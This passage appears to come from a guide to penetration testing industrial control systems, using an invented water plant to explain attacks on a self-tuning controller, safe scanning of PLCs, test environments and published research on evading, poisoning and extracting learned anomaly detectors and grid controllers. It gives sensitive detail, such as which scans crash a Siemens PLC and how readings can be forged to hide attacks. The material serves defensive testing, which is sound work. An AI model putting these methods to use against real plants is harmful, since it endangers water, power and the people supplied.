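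The two errors cancel while the forgery lasts, because the PLC reacts 2.5 times as strongly to changes that appear 0.4 times as large (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). The pump behaves normally, and the operators see an unusually steady chlorine level.

When the attacker stops, the true readings return, but the gains are still 2.5 times their normal value. If this loop can tolerate gains of only up to twice normal, each correction arrives too late and overshoots by more than the one before. The chlorine level swings more and more widely, possibly beyond both ends of its range, until the pump reaches its limits, an operator takes over or a later tuning run lowers the gains. The anomaly detector may well flag the swings, so the harm depends partly on how quickly somebody responds. An investigator who monitored the radio link at that point would find only genuine messages.

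With fixed gains, the same forgery would have made the PLC respond sluggishly, and the effect would have faded once the true readings returned. The tuning program let temporary access to a radio link cause a lasting change in the controller. Authenticating messages would block this attack at the start, and capping the gains at 1.5 times their original values would block it later, even if the attacker could still forge readings.

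### When AI leaves the reachable harm unchanged

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI adoption expands the attack surface of industrial control systems. This is almost always true if attack surface means the number of entry points, because a new component adds its own inputs, files and updates. But a plant owner has more reason to care about how much harm an attacker can cause, which does not necessarily increase.

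A water plant might install a detector that receives copies of sensor readings through a one-way gateway and can only alert the operators. If an attacker deceives it so that it raises no alarm, the water is no less safe than before the detector was installed, unless managers have cut back on manual water samples because they rely on it. An attacker might also cause so many false alarms that the operators ignore a real one. Testers therefore need to ask how the installation changed the staff's work as well as the network.

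Redundant sensors can also limit the harm. If the PLC compares two outlet sensors and holds the pump at a safe speed when they disagree, forging one reading achieves little. This protection fails if both sensors share an unauthenticated gateway.

An independent interlock can also limit the harm, but engineers sometimes overestimate its independence. Some indoor farms enrich the air with carbon dioxide, which is dangerous to workers at high concentrations. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* warns that an attacker can disable the alarms and emergency fans through the same unauthenticated protocols that operators use for normal control. It cites Triton, malware discovered in 2017 that attackers had used against an industrial plant's safety controllers. Triton did not target AI, but it is relevant because a safety argument for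 a learned component often depends on such a controller.

Removing AI does not necessarily remove the weakness, because conventional software that acts on sensor readings can have much the same exposed inputs. According to one study in Kim and colleagues' survey, real power grids rely mainly on physics-based algorithms, not AI. The researchers assumed full knowledge of such an algorithm, trained a neural network to imitate it and used the imitation to design attacks on it. The grids' reliance on physics-based algorithms also suggests that many published attacks on grid AI concern models that few grids use.

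A learned component increases the harm an attacker can cause when no independent limit applies and either its output can change the process or staff have dropped another safeguard because of it. Testers can check this by repeating a scenario with the component switched off, much as they froze the detector's pattern in the contractor's test.

### Laboratory evidence of attacks on AI

Kim and colleagues reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2026. Fifty-five use AI to detect attacks on industrial systems, and 46 concern attacks on AI itself. Of those 46, 20 cover evasion, 15 cover poisoning and 11 cover extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or learns about its training data. These counts show what researchers chose to publish, not how often attackers use each method. The reviewers included only open-access papers in English, which probably left out much of the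 literature.

The studies of attacks on AI are proposals and experiments, and the survey describes no attack on a learned model in a working plant. Some of the datasets it lists come from water and power testbeds, but others, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, are unrelated to industry. Kim and colleagues begin by saying that the risks of AI are "no longer theoretical". Their example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used its model Claude as a tool against about 30 organisations and did not target a plant's AI.

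Explanations of a model's decisions can also become part of the attack surface. Explanation methods score how much each input feature, such as one point in an electrical signal, contributed to an output. The scores help operators decide whether to trust the output, but attackers can also use them to choose which inputs to alter.

Sánchez Collado tested whether noisy training data could make a neural network miss disturbances in electrical signals. The network sorts signals, each with 640 features, into one normal class and 16 disturbance classes. Sánchez Collado added random noise to selected features in the training data, retrained the network and counted how many disturbed signals it then classified as normal.

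| Features altered in the training data | Overall accuracy | Disturbed signals classified as normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.15% | 26 |
| 160 chosen at random | 69.45% | 1,063 |
| 160 ranked highest by LIME | 38.88% | 141 |
| 43 ranked highly by both SHAP and LRP | 97.05% | 276 |

Random poisoning caused the most misclassifications, but it reduced accuracy so much that staff would probably notice. An attack based on the features that SHAP and LRP agreed on was stealthier. It caused about ten times as many misclassifications as the clean model made, while accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points. The number of misclassifications varied greatly between runs, with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 372. Choosing features with LIME alone worked worse than choosing them at random for an attacker who wanted disturbances to pass as normal.

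The results for two detectors of attacks on electrical substations were also mixed. The first detector examines current and voltage measurements. Random poisoning increased the number of attack messages it classified as normal from 81 to 97, and poisoning guided by a single explanation method increased it to between 182 and 197. Poisoning guided by the pooled top features of two methods left the count close to 81. The second detector, which examines a different substation protocol, classified no attacks as normal under any poisoning method.

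The attacker in these experiments could alter the training data directly, which real attackers may not be able to do. More generally, Sánchez Collado notes that it is difficult to turn a desired change in a model's features into a feasible change in real equipment or network traffic. The experiments still give testers a reason to ask who can see a model's explanations. Auditors and operators may need them, but there may be no need to show them on a public web page or through a supplier's shared account.

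### The August 2026 advisory

The best-documented recent field activity involves attacks made with AI. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. According to *Siemens PLC a Threat Target* (gHale, 2026), the most targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

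Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that unidentified attackers were using internet scanning services to find exposed PLCs and AI-generated scripts to exploit them. Their tools imitated legitimate monitoring software and could read and change a PLC's memory, configuration and control program. The agencies that issued the warning judged that the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They did not attribute the activity to any country, although they had warned in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting PLCs from several manufacturers.

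The targets were ordinary controllers, so a plant with no learned components faces the same threat. AI gave more people the ability to use connections that were already exposed. The agencies said it dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop working scripts. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security, says the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. Proctor has a commercial interest in the warning, but the agencies' description supports his point.

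Many owners do not know that their PLCs are exposed, because a supplier or integrator set up the connection. The agencies advised owners to inventory their PLCs, keep them off the internet, install patches and allow access only from authorised engineering workstations. At the invented plant, testers should therefore look for forgotten remote-access connections before they spend days trying to deceive the anomaly detector.

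## Testing controllers and devices without harming the plant

Testers usually look for forgotten connections with a scan, which sends messages to every address on a network and records the replies. A scan rarely causes trouble on an office network, but on a plant network it can stop a PLC, and then nothing adjusts the pump or valve that the PLC was controlling.

### How a scan can stop a controller

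Many older controllers have a low-powered processor and a minimal version of the internet protocols. According to *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026), their designers optimised them purely for the control cycle. Each incoming packet interrupts the processor, so a fast enough stream of packets uses up the time the controller needs to read sensors and command actuators.

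In *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology* (2024), Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues measured how network traffic affected a test system at Lancaster University, where a real Siemens ET-200S PLC and operator screen controlled a simulated water tank. They first sent pings, the simplest kind of network message, at increasing rates. The PLC's replies slowed considerably at about 400 packets per second, or 25.6 kilobytes per second, although it dropped no packets until about 40,000 per second. The operator screen lost nearly all packets at 1,000 per second without slowing first. The team concluded that no tool should exceed 25.6 kilobytes per second in that environment.

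They then tried port scans, which check which of a device's network ports accept connections. The team ran ten of the scan methods in Nmap, a popular scanning tool, for 15 minutes each. Four considerably increased both the PLC's execution time and its response time. One was the SYN scan, which starts connections without completing them, so the PLC keeps reserving resources for them. Scans that completed each connection were among the safest, though about 9 per cent of execution times still exceeded 100 milliseconds. A delay of that size hardly matters to a chlorine loop that takes minutes to respond, but it could matter on a fast packaging line.

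Some messages disrupted the PLC because of their content rather than their number. Two vulnerability scanners, Nessus and OpenVAS, put it into an error state, as did Nmap's version detection. The PLC lost contact with the operator screen and the actuators, and recovered only after a power cycle and a master reset. Loading an error-handling block into the PLC prevented the crashes with Nessus and OpenVAS. The team found no remedy for Nmap's version detection, which sends a request that this PLC cannot process. The operator screen, which runs a version of Windows, tolerated all three tools.

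These figures describe one PLC model and should not be used as limits for another. *An Analysis of Adversary-Centric Security Testing within Information and Operational Technology Environments* (Staves, Gouglidis and Hutchison, 2023) reports from earlier tests on several vendors' devices that testing easily disrupted older OT equipment, but modern equipment was much more resilient. Pen Test Partners' *You can pen test OT networks without breaking them* adds that firewalls and engineering workstations almost always withstand conventional techniques. The company sells such tests and so has an interest in this claim, but the Lancaster operator screen also withstood every port scan. A complete ban on live testing would exclude the machines an attacker has to get through to reach the PLC.

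### Precautions on a live network

Testers can learn a lot before they send anything. A network switch can copy its traffic to a spare port, and a hardware tap can copy traffic from a cable. From the copy, testers learn which devices communicate, which protocols they use and whether they encrypt their messages, without adding to the controllers' workload. They will miss any device that stays silent while they listen, and they cannot learn how a device would handle messages that nobody sends during that time.

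Plant documents fill some of the gaps. Ankele, Marksteiner and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements and Recommendations for IoT/IIoT Models to automate Security Assurance*, listed the inputs that testing tools need, from network addresses for reconnaissance to software and protocol versions for gaining access. They wanted to extract these from engineers' design models so that tests could run automatically. A tester can use the same list to decide what to request from the client. If an engineer can look up the PLC's firmware version, the tester doesn't need to run the version scan that crashed the Lancaster PLC.

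When testers do send messages, they limit the rate. Nmap's "polite" setting sends messages one at a time and waits 0.4 seconds between them. At that rate, checking all 65,535 TCP ports on one device takes more than seven hours. The "sneaky" setting, which waits 15 seconds, would need more than eleven days, so in practice testers check a short list of likely ports. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that attack PLCs, also limits the agents to ten protocol operations per second.

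If equipment must go offline for a test, NIST advises scheduling the test during a planned outage whenever possible. It also advises taking extra care that tests on other networks do not spread into OT. NIST recommends independent testers but does not require them, even for high-impact OT systems, because few people have the necessary expertise.

The testers and plant staff also need to agree on stop conditions, the signs that they should end a test at once, such as a longer PLC cycle, a frozen operator screen or an alarm that nobody can explain. Staff must be ready to take manual control even without the screen. In the Lancaster crash, the screen could no longer reach the PLC, so an operator would have needed a switch at the pump and some other way to read the water level.

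Staves and colleagues use a fault tree, a standard tool of safety engineering, to estimate the danger of a test. They start with a harmful event, here an overflowing tank, and work down to the basic events that could combine to cause it. Their tree gives five combinations. Each pairs the same basic event, E₁, with one of five disturbances that a test might cause, such as network congestion or a crash. If the events are independent, then

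P(overflow) ≤ P(E₁) · [P(E₂) + P(E₃) + P(E₄) + P(E₅) + P(E₆)]

Suppose E₁, the pump running while the tank is nearly full, is true 10 per cent of the time, and each of five disturbances has a 1 per cent chance of occurring. The risk of an overflow is then at most 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. If staff can restore control before the tank fills, testers can reduce the first factor almost to zero by waiting until the tank is nearly empty, without making any tool safer.

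The formula's inputs are hard to obtain. Staves and colleagues estimated a chance of about 1 in 94 million that the PLC's response time would exceed 15 milliseconds at their traffic limit. They had 15 minutes of data, about 360,000 packets, so the estimate depends on a curve fitted to much more common delays. The 15-millisecond threshold was also an arbitrary example.

### Four places to test

NIST expects the owner to use a risk analysis to decide whether to test on the live system, an offline replica or a laboratory system. Staves and colleagues rank the options by risk and accuracy, with the live plant highest on both and document review lowest. The table compares four test environments, including a hardware-in-the-loop setup, which connects a real controller to a simulated physical process.

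| Place | What it can show | What it misses | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live plant | The actual settings, connections, learned state and staff response | Any attack too dangerous to try | Injury, damage or an interrupted supply |
| Offline replica | How the same device models and software versions respond to scans and attacks | The physical process, undocumented connections and often the current learned state | Damage to spare equipment, and false confidence if the copy differs |
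| Hardware-in-the-loop | How an attack on a real controller would move the process, even into unsafe states | Any behaviour missing from the process model, and much of the wider network | Damage to the spare controller, and wrong conclusions from a poor model |
| Full simulation | Large networks, rare conditions and many repeated runs | Crashes and timing faults specific to real devices | Wrong conclusions from poor models of both devices and process |

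The best place to test depends on what the testers want to learn. A full simulation would probably not have revealed the Lancaster crashes, because a simulated PLC would not contain the faulty code that mishandled the request. A bare PLC on a bench could reveal them but could not show whether a tank would overflow. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can do both. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes one such testbed for small-scale electricity generation and storage. Researchers combined physical equipment with a real-time simulator and ran penetration tests on the testbed.

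Physical equipment is expensive, so researchers use substitutes. Some use a tabletop model factory made by Fischertechnik, which *CoFacS* (2025) mentions as the basis of several physical and hybrid testbeds. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) instead represents the industrial process with a digital twin, a detailed virtual replica, but warns that simplified models can leave out too much.

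The model of the invented plant must include the delay between the dosing pump and the outlet sensor. Without it, the inflated gains from the forged-radio attack could look stable in simulation, and the testers would dismiss a serious attack.

### Copying what the plant has learned

A replica can have the same hardware, software and settings as the plant and still behave differently, because its learned components have not processed the same data. Suppose the replica's anomaly detector uses the baseline that the supplier installed in January, when the dosing pump averaged 40 per cent of full speed. By July, the live detector has learned an average of 55 per cent. Each detector raises an alert when the speed is more than 10 percentage points from its stored average. An attack that quickly pushes the pump to 60 per cent will trigger an alert on the replica but not in the plant, so the testers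 would wrongly conclude that the plant can still detect it.

The best remedy is to copy the learned parameters from the live supervisory computer and record the time. If the supplier's software cannot export them, testers may be able to rebuild them by replaying stored readings. When two copies of the running-average detector from the first section receive the same reading, both averages move a fraction a of the way towards it. The gap between them therefore shrinks by that fraction with each reading. If a is 0.01, 500 readings shrink a gap of 15 points to about 0.1.

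Replaying works only if the historian kept every reading, but many historians store averages or discard small changes. It also works poorly for a model that gives old data lasting weight, because the testers would need the whole history since installation, including any times staff reset the model.

The tuning program also keeps learning on the replica. If simulated chlorine responds to the pump more weakly than real chlorine does, the next hourly run will raise the gains to suit the simulation. After a few hours, the replica's controller will have gains that the plant's controller never had. Testers can avoid this by restoring the saved state before every run.

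### Testing tools and the evidence for them

Asset discovery tools identify the devices on a network. PLCScan, for example, can read a PLC's name, firmware version and serial number. Staves and colleagues cite a comparison of such tools that found none came with information about its effect on the industrial process, so testers need to try a tool on spare equipment first.

Protocol testing tools examine how a device handles industrial messages. SimaticScan, which works only on Siemens devices, checks whether someone without permission can read or change a PLC's data. It can also fuzz the PLC by sending it many malformed inputs to see whether any cause a fault. *Use of Accessible Information to Improve Industrial Security Testing* reports finding eight critical vulnerabilities in industrial components by using available information to improve black-box tests. Because fuzzing is often meant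 to crash its target, it should be done on a test bench rather than on equipment running the plant.

*ICSSPulse* (Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues, February 2026) presents an open-source platform that scans networks and reads and writes values over two industrial protocols, Modbus and OPC UA. A language model then drafts a report from the results. The team tried the platform on three Modbus devices simulated in software, a simulated water tank and a simulated production line. The platform found the active services, listed the values they exposed and changed some of them, including how far the tank's fill valve was open and the speed of a motor.

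None of the simulated targets required authentication, so the trial shows that ICSSPulse can use the protocols correctly but not that it can get past a defence. The team used no real controllers, so the results do not show whether an old PLC would survive the platform's scans. Takaronis and colleagues consider the platform suitable for small and medium-sized laboratories. Because it sends its findings to OpenAI's model to draft reports, a plant owner should decide beforehand whether the findings may leave the site. The model produced one version for technicians and another for executives, but the team reports no measure of the drafts' accuracy.

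Sbai, Asif and colleagues (2025) timed scripted and manual attacks in *Automated Penetration Testing for Industrial IoT Systems*. One script took control of the target in 17 seconds, and a second method, which used a database of scan results, took about 37 seconds. The manual attack took 60.47 seconds, but starting the software and setting up the command took about 52 of those seconds.

The target was Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable Unix system running on a virtual machine, so the experiment provides little evidence about industrial devices. The times also exclude writing the script and the earlier vulnerability scan, which used Nessus, one of the tools that stopped the Lancaster PLC. Sbai and colleagues also demonstrated a script that probes every address on a network in turn. On a plant network that would include the PLC, and saving 43 seconds does not justify the risk.

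Firmware analysis is safer because testers work on a copy. *Ethical hacking for IoT* (Yaacoub, Noura and colleagues, 2023) lists Binwalk, which extracts the files from a device's firmware, and Firmwalker, which searches them. Testers look for stored passwords, keys and outdated software. They can sometimes also run the firmware on an ordinary computer (emulation), though it may fail without the device's sensors and radio. For controllers, *PLC-BinX* (2026) presents a framework for analysing compiled PLC code from different platforms. Even a small change to this code can alter the physical process, so testers should also compare the program in the PLC with the approved version.

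Adversary emulation reproduces the known methods of real attackers, often to see whether staff notice. MITRE's *Guarding the Grid* (2024) provides a method for modelling threats, a reference architecture and a collection of attacker behaviours for sites that combine office and plant networks. SANS's *Breaking the Grid* discusses using Caldera, an emulation platform, to automate such exercises in OT. Testers can run the exercise on the live office network and switch to a replica before any step that would reach a controller.

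### Testing a newly deployed system

At a new plant, testers may be able to test the real equipment before anyone depends on it. *Penetration Testing of Newly-Deployed Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sets out a seven-stage method and applies it to a newly designed microgrid, a small local electricity network. Its main idea is to reuse the threat model that engineers made during design to set the test's scope and choose individual checks.

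Design engineers often use STRIDE, which sorts threats into six broad categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) had already shown how to apply it to a microgrid by identifying assets, drawing data flows, marking the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts and ranking the threats. But a category like "tampering" is too broad to plan a test around, so the seven-stage method links the STRIDE categories to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of more specific attack techniques.

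The microgrid case shows that testers can build a test plan from a design-stage threat model, but not how much time the method would save at other sites. The method also depends on the quality of the original threat model. If the designers of the invented plant had left out the tuning program's permission to write to the PLC, a test scoped from their work could leave it out too. Testing that plant before start-up would also be limited, because the adaptive components would not yet have learned from normal operation.

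### A test plan for the invented plant

The plan below covers the water plant's devices and PLC. The client has bought a spare PLC of the same model and firmware version, a spare sensor and a spare gateway. The test bench also has a copy of the supervisory computer and a simulation of the chlorine process.

| Target | Checks at the live plant | Checks on the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access and firewall | Search for exposed services from the internet and the office network | Try any exploit that could interrupt traffic |
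| Outlet sensor and radio link | Listen for encryption and authentication | Analyse the firmware, and send forged and repeated messages inside a shielded enclosure |
| Gateway | Review accounts, software versions and cloud connections | Attack the login page and fuzz the protocols |
| Supervisory computer | Review patches and the tuning program's permissions | Exploit weaknesses and try to misuse the tuning program's access |
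| PLC | A plant engineer reads the firmware version and compares the program with the approved copy | Scan ports, fuzz protocols and attempt unauthorised writes with the simulated process connected |

The testers begin with documents and a week of passive listening. They then measure on the bench what the equipment can tolerate. If the spare PLC begins to slow at 600 packets per second, they might set a limit of 100 for the live network, to allow for normal traffic and differences between devices. They also crash the spare PLC deliberately and time the recovery. In this example it takes 20 minutes, but the chlorine level may stay out of range for only 10, so the plant cannot rely on restarting the PLC. Before any active live test, the operators practise dosing by hand, using the switch at the pump and a portable chlorine meter, until they can take over within three minutes.

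The live checks on the firewall and gateway take place on a weekday morning, when experienced staff are present. The test stops if the independent instrument shows chlorine below 0.7 or above 1.6 milligrams per litre, if the PLC's cycle time doubles, if the operator screen freezes for ten seconds or if any operator asks. The chlorine limits alone would give a late warning, because the water takes minutes to reach the outlet.

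If bench tests show that an attacker on the plant network can change the PLC's gains without a password, the client may want proof that the live PLC has the same weakness. During a planned outage, with the dosing pump isolated, the testers can change a value in a memory location that the control program does not use. A plant engineer chooses the location and restores the value afterwards. This confirms write access without a password and does not change the dose, and the bench results show what an attacker could do with that access.

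The outage itself could affect the learned components. With the pump isolated, the anomaly detector would add hours of unusual readings to its normal pattern, and the tuning program might learn that chlorine no longer responds to the pump. NIST says an assessment should not cause unintentional changes to the system. The operators therefore save the learned state and pause both programs before the outage, and turn learning back on only after the plant is running steadily again.

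## Testing learned detectors and controllers

The testers can attack the invented plant's anomaly detector and tuning program on the same test bench as the spare PLC. They are looking for weaknesses in what a model has learned, so a vulnerability scan, which looks for flaws such as outdated software, is little help. They search for inputs that a trained model handles wrongly (evasion), retrain copies of the model on altered data (poisoning), and try to build a working copy from the model's outputs (extraction). As before, a successful attack counts as a penetration only if it also defeats an operational objective.

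### Evasion as a constrained search

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the usual mathematical statement of evasion. For a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for the nearest altered input x′ that changes the model's output:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for a measure of distance. A second version limits this distance and looks for the change that affects the output most. Researchers first developed such attacks for images, where an attacker can usually change any pixel and a change counts as "small" if a person would not notice it.

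A plant adds two constraints. If δ is the set of changes to the sensor readings x, the testers' problem becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to

- the chosen failure occurs when the readings are x + δ
- δᵢ = 0 for every sensor i that the attacker does not control
- the process could physically produce the readings x + δ

Testers can measure distance by counting the altered sensors, taking the largest single change, or combining all the changes into one figure. In a plant, the count is often the most useful because each extra sensor may require a separate break-in.

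Suppose the invented plant's detector expects the pump speed, in per cent, to be half the water flow, in cubic metres per hour, and raises an alert when the two differ by more than 10 points. An attack elsewhere has driven the pump to 70 per cent while the flow is 100, so the difference is 20 points (70 − 100/2) and the detector raises an alert. An attacker who can alter only the flow reading has to raise it to 120 to bring the difference down to 10 (70 − 120/2) and avoid the alert. The smallest successful change is therefore 20 cubic metres per hour.

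Now suppose a second flow meter is further up the same pipe, and the detector also checks that the two meters agree to within 5. The attacker can raise the first reading only to 105, which leaves a difference of 17.5 points, so the search has no solution. Testers who forgot the second meter would report an attack that could not work. If the attacker controls both meters, the search has a solution again.

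*ConAML* (2020) applied constraints of this kind to flow meters in SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. It identified the inequalities that the readings must satisfy and confirmed them with the testbed's managers. It still constructed false flow readings that evaded a learned detector.

Physical constraints also apply only where a plant has instruments to check them. SWaT's public dataset, which many of these experiments use, covers eleven days of continuous operation. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, the first seven days were normal and the last four contained 36 attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which physical rules extracted automatically from plant records flagged only 13 to 16 of those attacks. The rest affected stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. Testers should therefore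 record which physical checks the plant performs, rather than assume it will reject implausible readings.

### Detectors on water testbeds

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed of the early experiments. The team attacked a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. The detector raises an alarm when the network reproduces new readings badly. The team used data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and from 82 sensors in WADI, a real testbed.

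The study compared three ways of hiding an attack that was already disturbing the process. In a replay, the attacker sends old readings from a normal period. In a search, an attacker who knows the detector changes readings step by step until the alarm stops. In the imitation method, the attacker knows almost nothing about the detector but trains a second autoencoder on intercepted normal traffic, then uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it caught.

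| Dataset and readings under the attacker's control | No concealment | Replay | Search | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, one PLC's sensors | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, one PLC's sensors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On WADI, an attacker who knew the detector needed to change only 4 of the 82 sensors to reduce recall to 0.12. Replaying old readings from only a few sensors can fail because they no longer match the live readings from the others. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay performs badly unless the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the readings, and later papers repeat the figure. It fits a set of BATADAL runs in which replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 variables caused more alarms, but it is not a general threshold, because replaying one PLC's sensors on the same dataset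 worked almost as well as the newer methods.

The imitation method took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings and needed little data. With only 16 hours of intercepted WADI traffic and control of all the readings, it cut recall to 0.24. The team also tried both new methods on the live testbed, disturbing the process in five ways for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five disturbances without concealment and none with it, but the simulated attacker could alter every reading.

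Other early results support this. Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on SWaT by compromising an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), though they assumed full knowledge of the detector. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reduced a SWaT detector's accuracy from 89.40 to 28.84 per cent. It then required the false data to also satisfy the testbed's rule checkers, which monitor 20 actuators and 11 sensors. Of the attacks that the checkers detected, 71.28 per cent broke the same rule. One well-chosen rule can evidently catch much of what the checkers detect, but a plant that relies on it gives an attacker a clear target.

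Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 mostly require less of the attacker than earlier ones. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) attacks a detector through neighbouring sensors, knowing only which sensors the model treats as related. Protecting the most important sensor may therefore not protect how the detector classifies it. *Baiting AI* (2026) uses an adversary that learns its strategy by trial and error, which reduces the need for detailed knowledge of the target. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (October 2026) changes only when messages arrive, so a test that altered only their values would miss it.

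### Why recorded data can mislead

Most of these experiments used recorded data, so the process couldn't react to the attack. In a closed loop, its reaction may defeat an attack that worked on recorded data or make a seemingly harmless attack serious.

Erba and colleagues altered the copies of the readings that PLCs sent to the supervisory system, while the PLCs kept the true values. At the invented plant, a contractor who tampers with the outlet sensor changes what both the PLC and the detector receive. The PLC then changes the pump speed, so the process no longer matches the recording, and the false chlorine readings have to fit the changed process. One earlier study, cited in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025), dealt with this by creating separate false values for the PLC and the detector. That needs more access, so the testers should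 check whether their stated attacker has it.

Feedback can also cancel an attack. Suppose an attacker makes the dosing pump deliver 10 per cent more chlorine than the PLC commands. The sensor reads high, and the PLC's integral term slows the pump until the reading returns to 1.0. The chlorine level rises only briefly unless the pump reaches its limits, whereas a calculation that considers only the pump would predict a 10 per cent overdose. The PLC can't correct for a tampered sensor in this way because it no longer has an accurate reading.

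Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) describe the same effect in learned controllers in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If an attacker alters a controller's commands but not its observations, a well-trained controller tends to correct the error at the next step. But their attacker still steered a simulated robot to the wrong destination about 11 times per 1,000 steps in the easier of two environments, and about 5 times in the harder one.

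The control loop can make the same disturbance shrink or grow. Suppose each cycle of correction multiplies the gap between the true chlorine level and the set point by a factor r. If r is 0.8, a gap of 0.2 milligrams per litre shrinks to about 0.02 after ten cycles (0.2 × 0.8¹⁰). If r is −1.1, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the same initial gap grows to about 0.52 after ten cycles.

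The earlier attack on the tuning program uses forged radio readings to change r. The damage appears after the forgery stops, and a test on recorded readings would miss it. Testers would have to run the PLC, the tuning program and the simulated process together for several hours to find it.

Testers also need to measure harm and detection in the same run, because an attack that evades the detector in one run and overdoses the water in another may not be able to do both at once. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) measures an attack by the harm it can cause while undetected, and examines when false data in a feedback loop can keep growing without alerting a detector that monitors the controller's output.

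### Attacks on power-grid controllers

The best evidence on learned controllers comes from simulated power grids. These controllers reroute power and adjust generators to prevent blackouts. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions work well. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked controllers that had won or placed in an international competition. A full simulated scenario covers three days in 864 five-minute steps.

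The attacker could disconnect one power line every 50 steps, chosen from about a sixth of the lines. The team excluded any line whose loss alone would cause an immediate blackout. The controller received true readings of the damaged grid, so this was not evasion. The researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning too, rewarding it when the controller did badly, and compared it with an attacker that chose lines at random. One winning controller lasted all 864 steps without an attacker, 104 against random attacks and 7 against the trained attacker.

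The team then tried adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns. They gave another winning controller 100 rounds of ordinary training and then 100 rounds against a fixed attacker. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout.

| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
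| Trained | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the strong attacker extended survival under that attack from about 4 hours to 28, and also improved performance when nobody attacked. Training against random attacks helped against random attacks but apparently not against the trained attacker. (The difference between 46 and 24 steps is not much larger than the variation between runs.)

Even the best controller in the table failed well before the end of the three days. The defence also had an advantage in this test, because Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and left repeated training of both sides to future work. A real attacker could adapt to the improved controller. Testers who assess a hardened model should therefore search for new attacks against it as well as repeating the old ones.

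Adversarial training also gave Lee and colleagues' robots partial protection. They halved the rate of successful targeted attacks, but had to combine adversarial training with transfer learning, which reuses what a model has already learned.

Later grid research has refined but not overturned these results. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), controllers trained with an opponent earned less reward, but their results varied much less between runs. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that controllers still struggled under attack in its experiments on a small 14-node grid, and notes a large gap between such test cases and real networks.

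In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked the inputs of a controller that sets inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour to keep voltages within limits. The attacker knew the model's internals and could falsify voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage. One method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the most damaging direction once and takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps and keeps the total change within the 10% limit after each one.

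| Measure, over 50 simulated days | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (higher is better) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

PGD caused 81 per cent more violations than FGSM but reduced the controller's reward less. The reward also counts power losses and the wear from switching equipment, so it is a poor substitute for the operational objective. Testers who compared the attacks by reward would have wrongly judged FGSM more dangerous.

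The test also favored the attacker, because it limited the size of each false reading but did not require the false voltages to be consistent with one another. A grid operator's other checks might reject some of them. Chung and Zhang later used PGD attacks in training the controller, and report that it then kept voltages stable in their simulated attacks.

### Poisoned training data

To test for poisoning, testers train several copies of a model, some on clean data and some on altered data, and compare their results on records that none of the copies has used. They do this on a test bench because altering the live historian would damage the plant's records and might affect the next real model. The method suits a model that staff train before installation, but a model that keeps learning during operation needs a different poisoning test.

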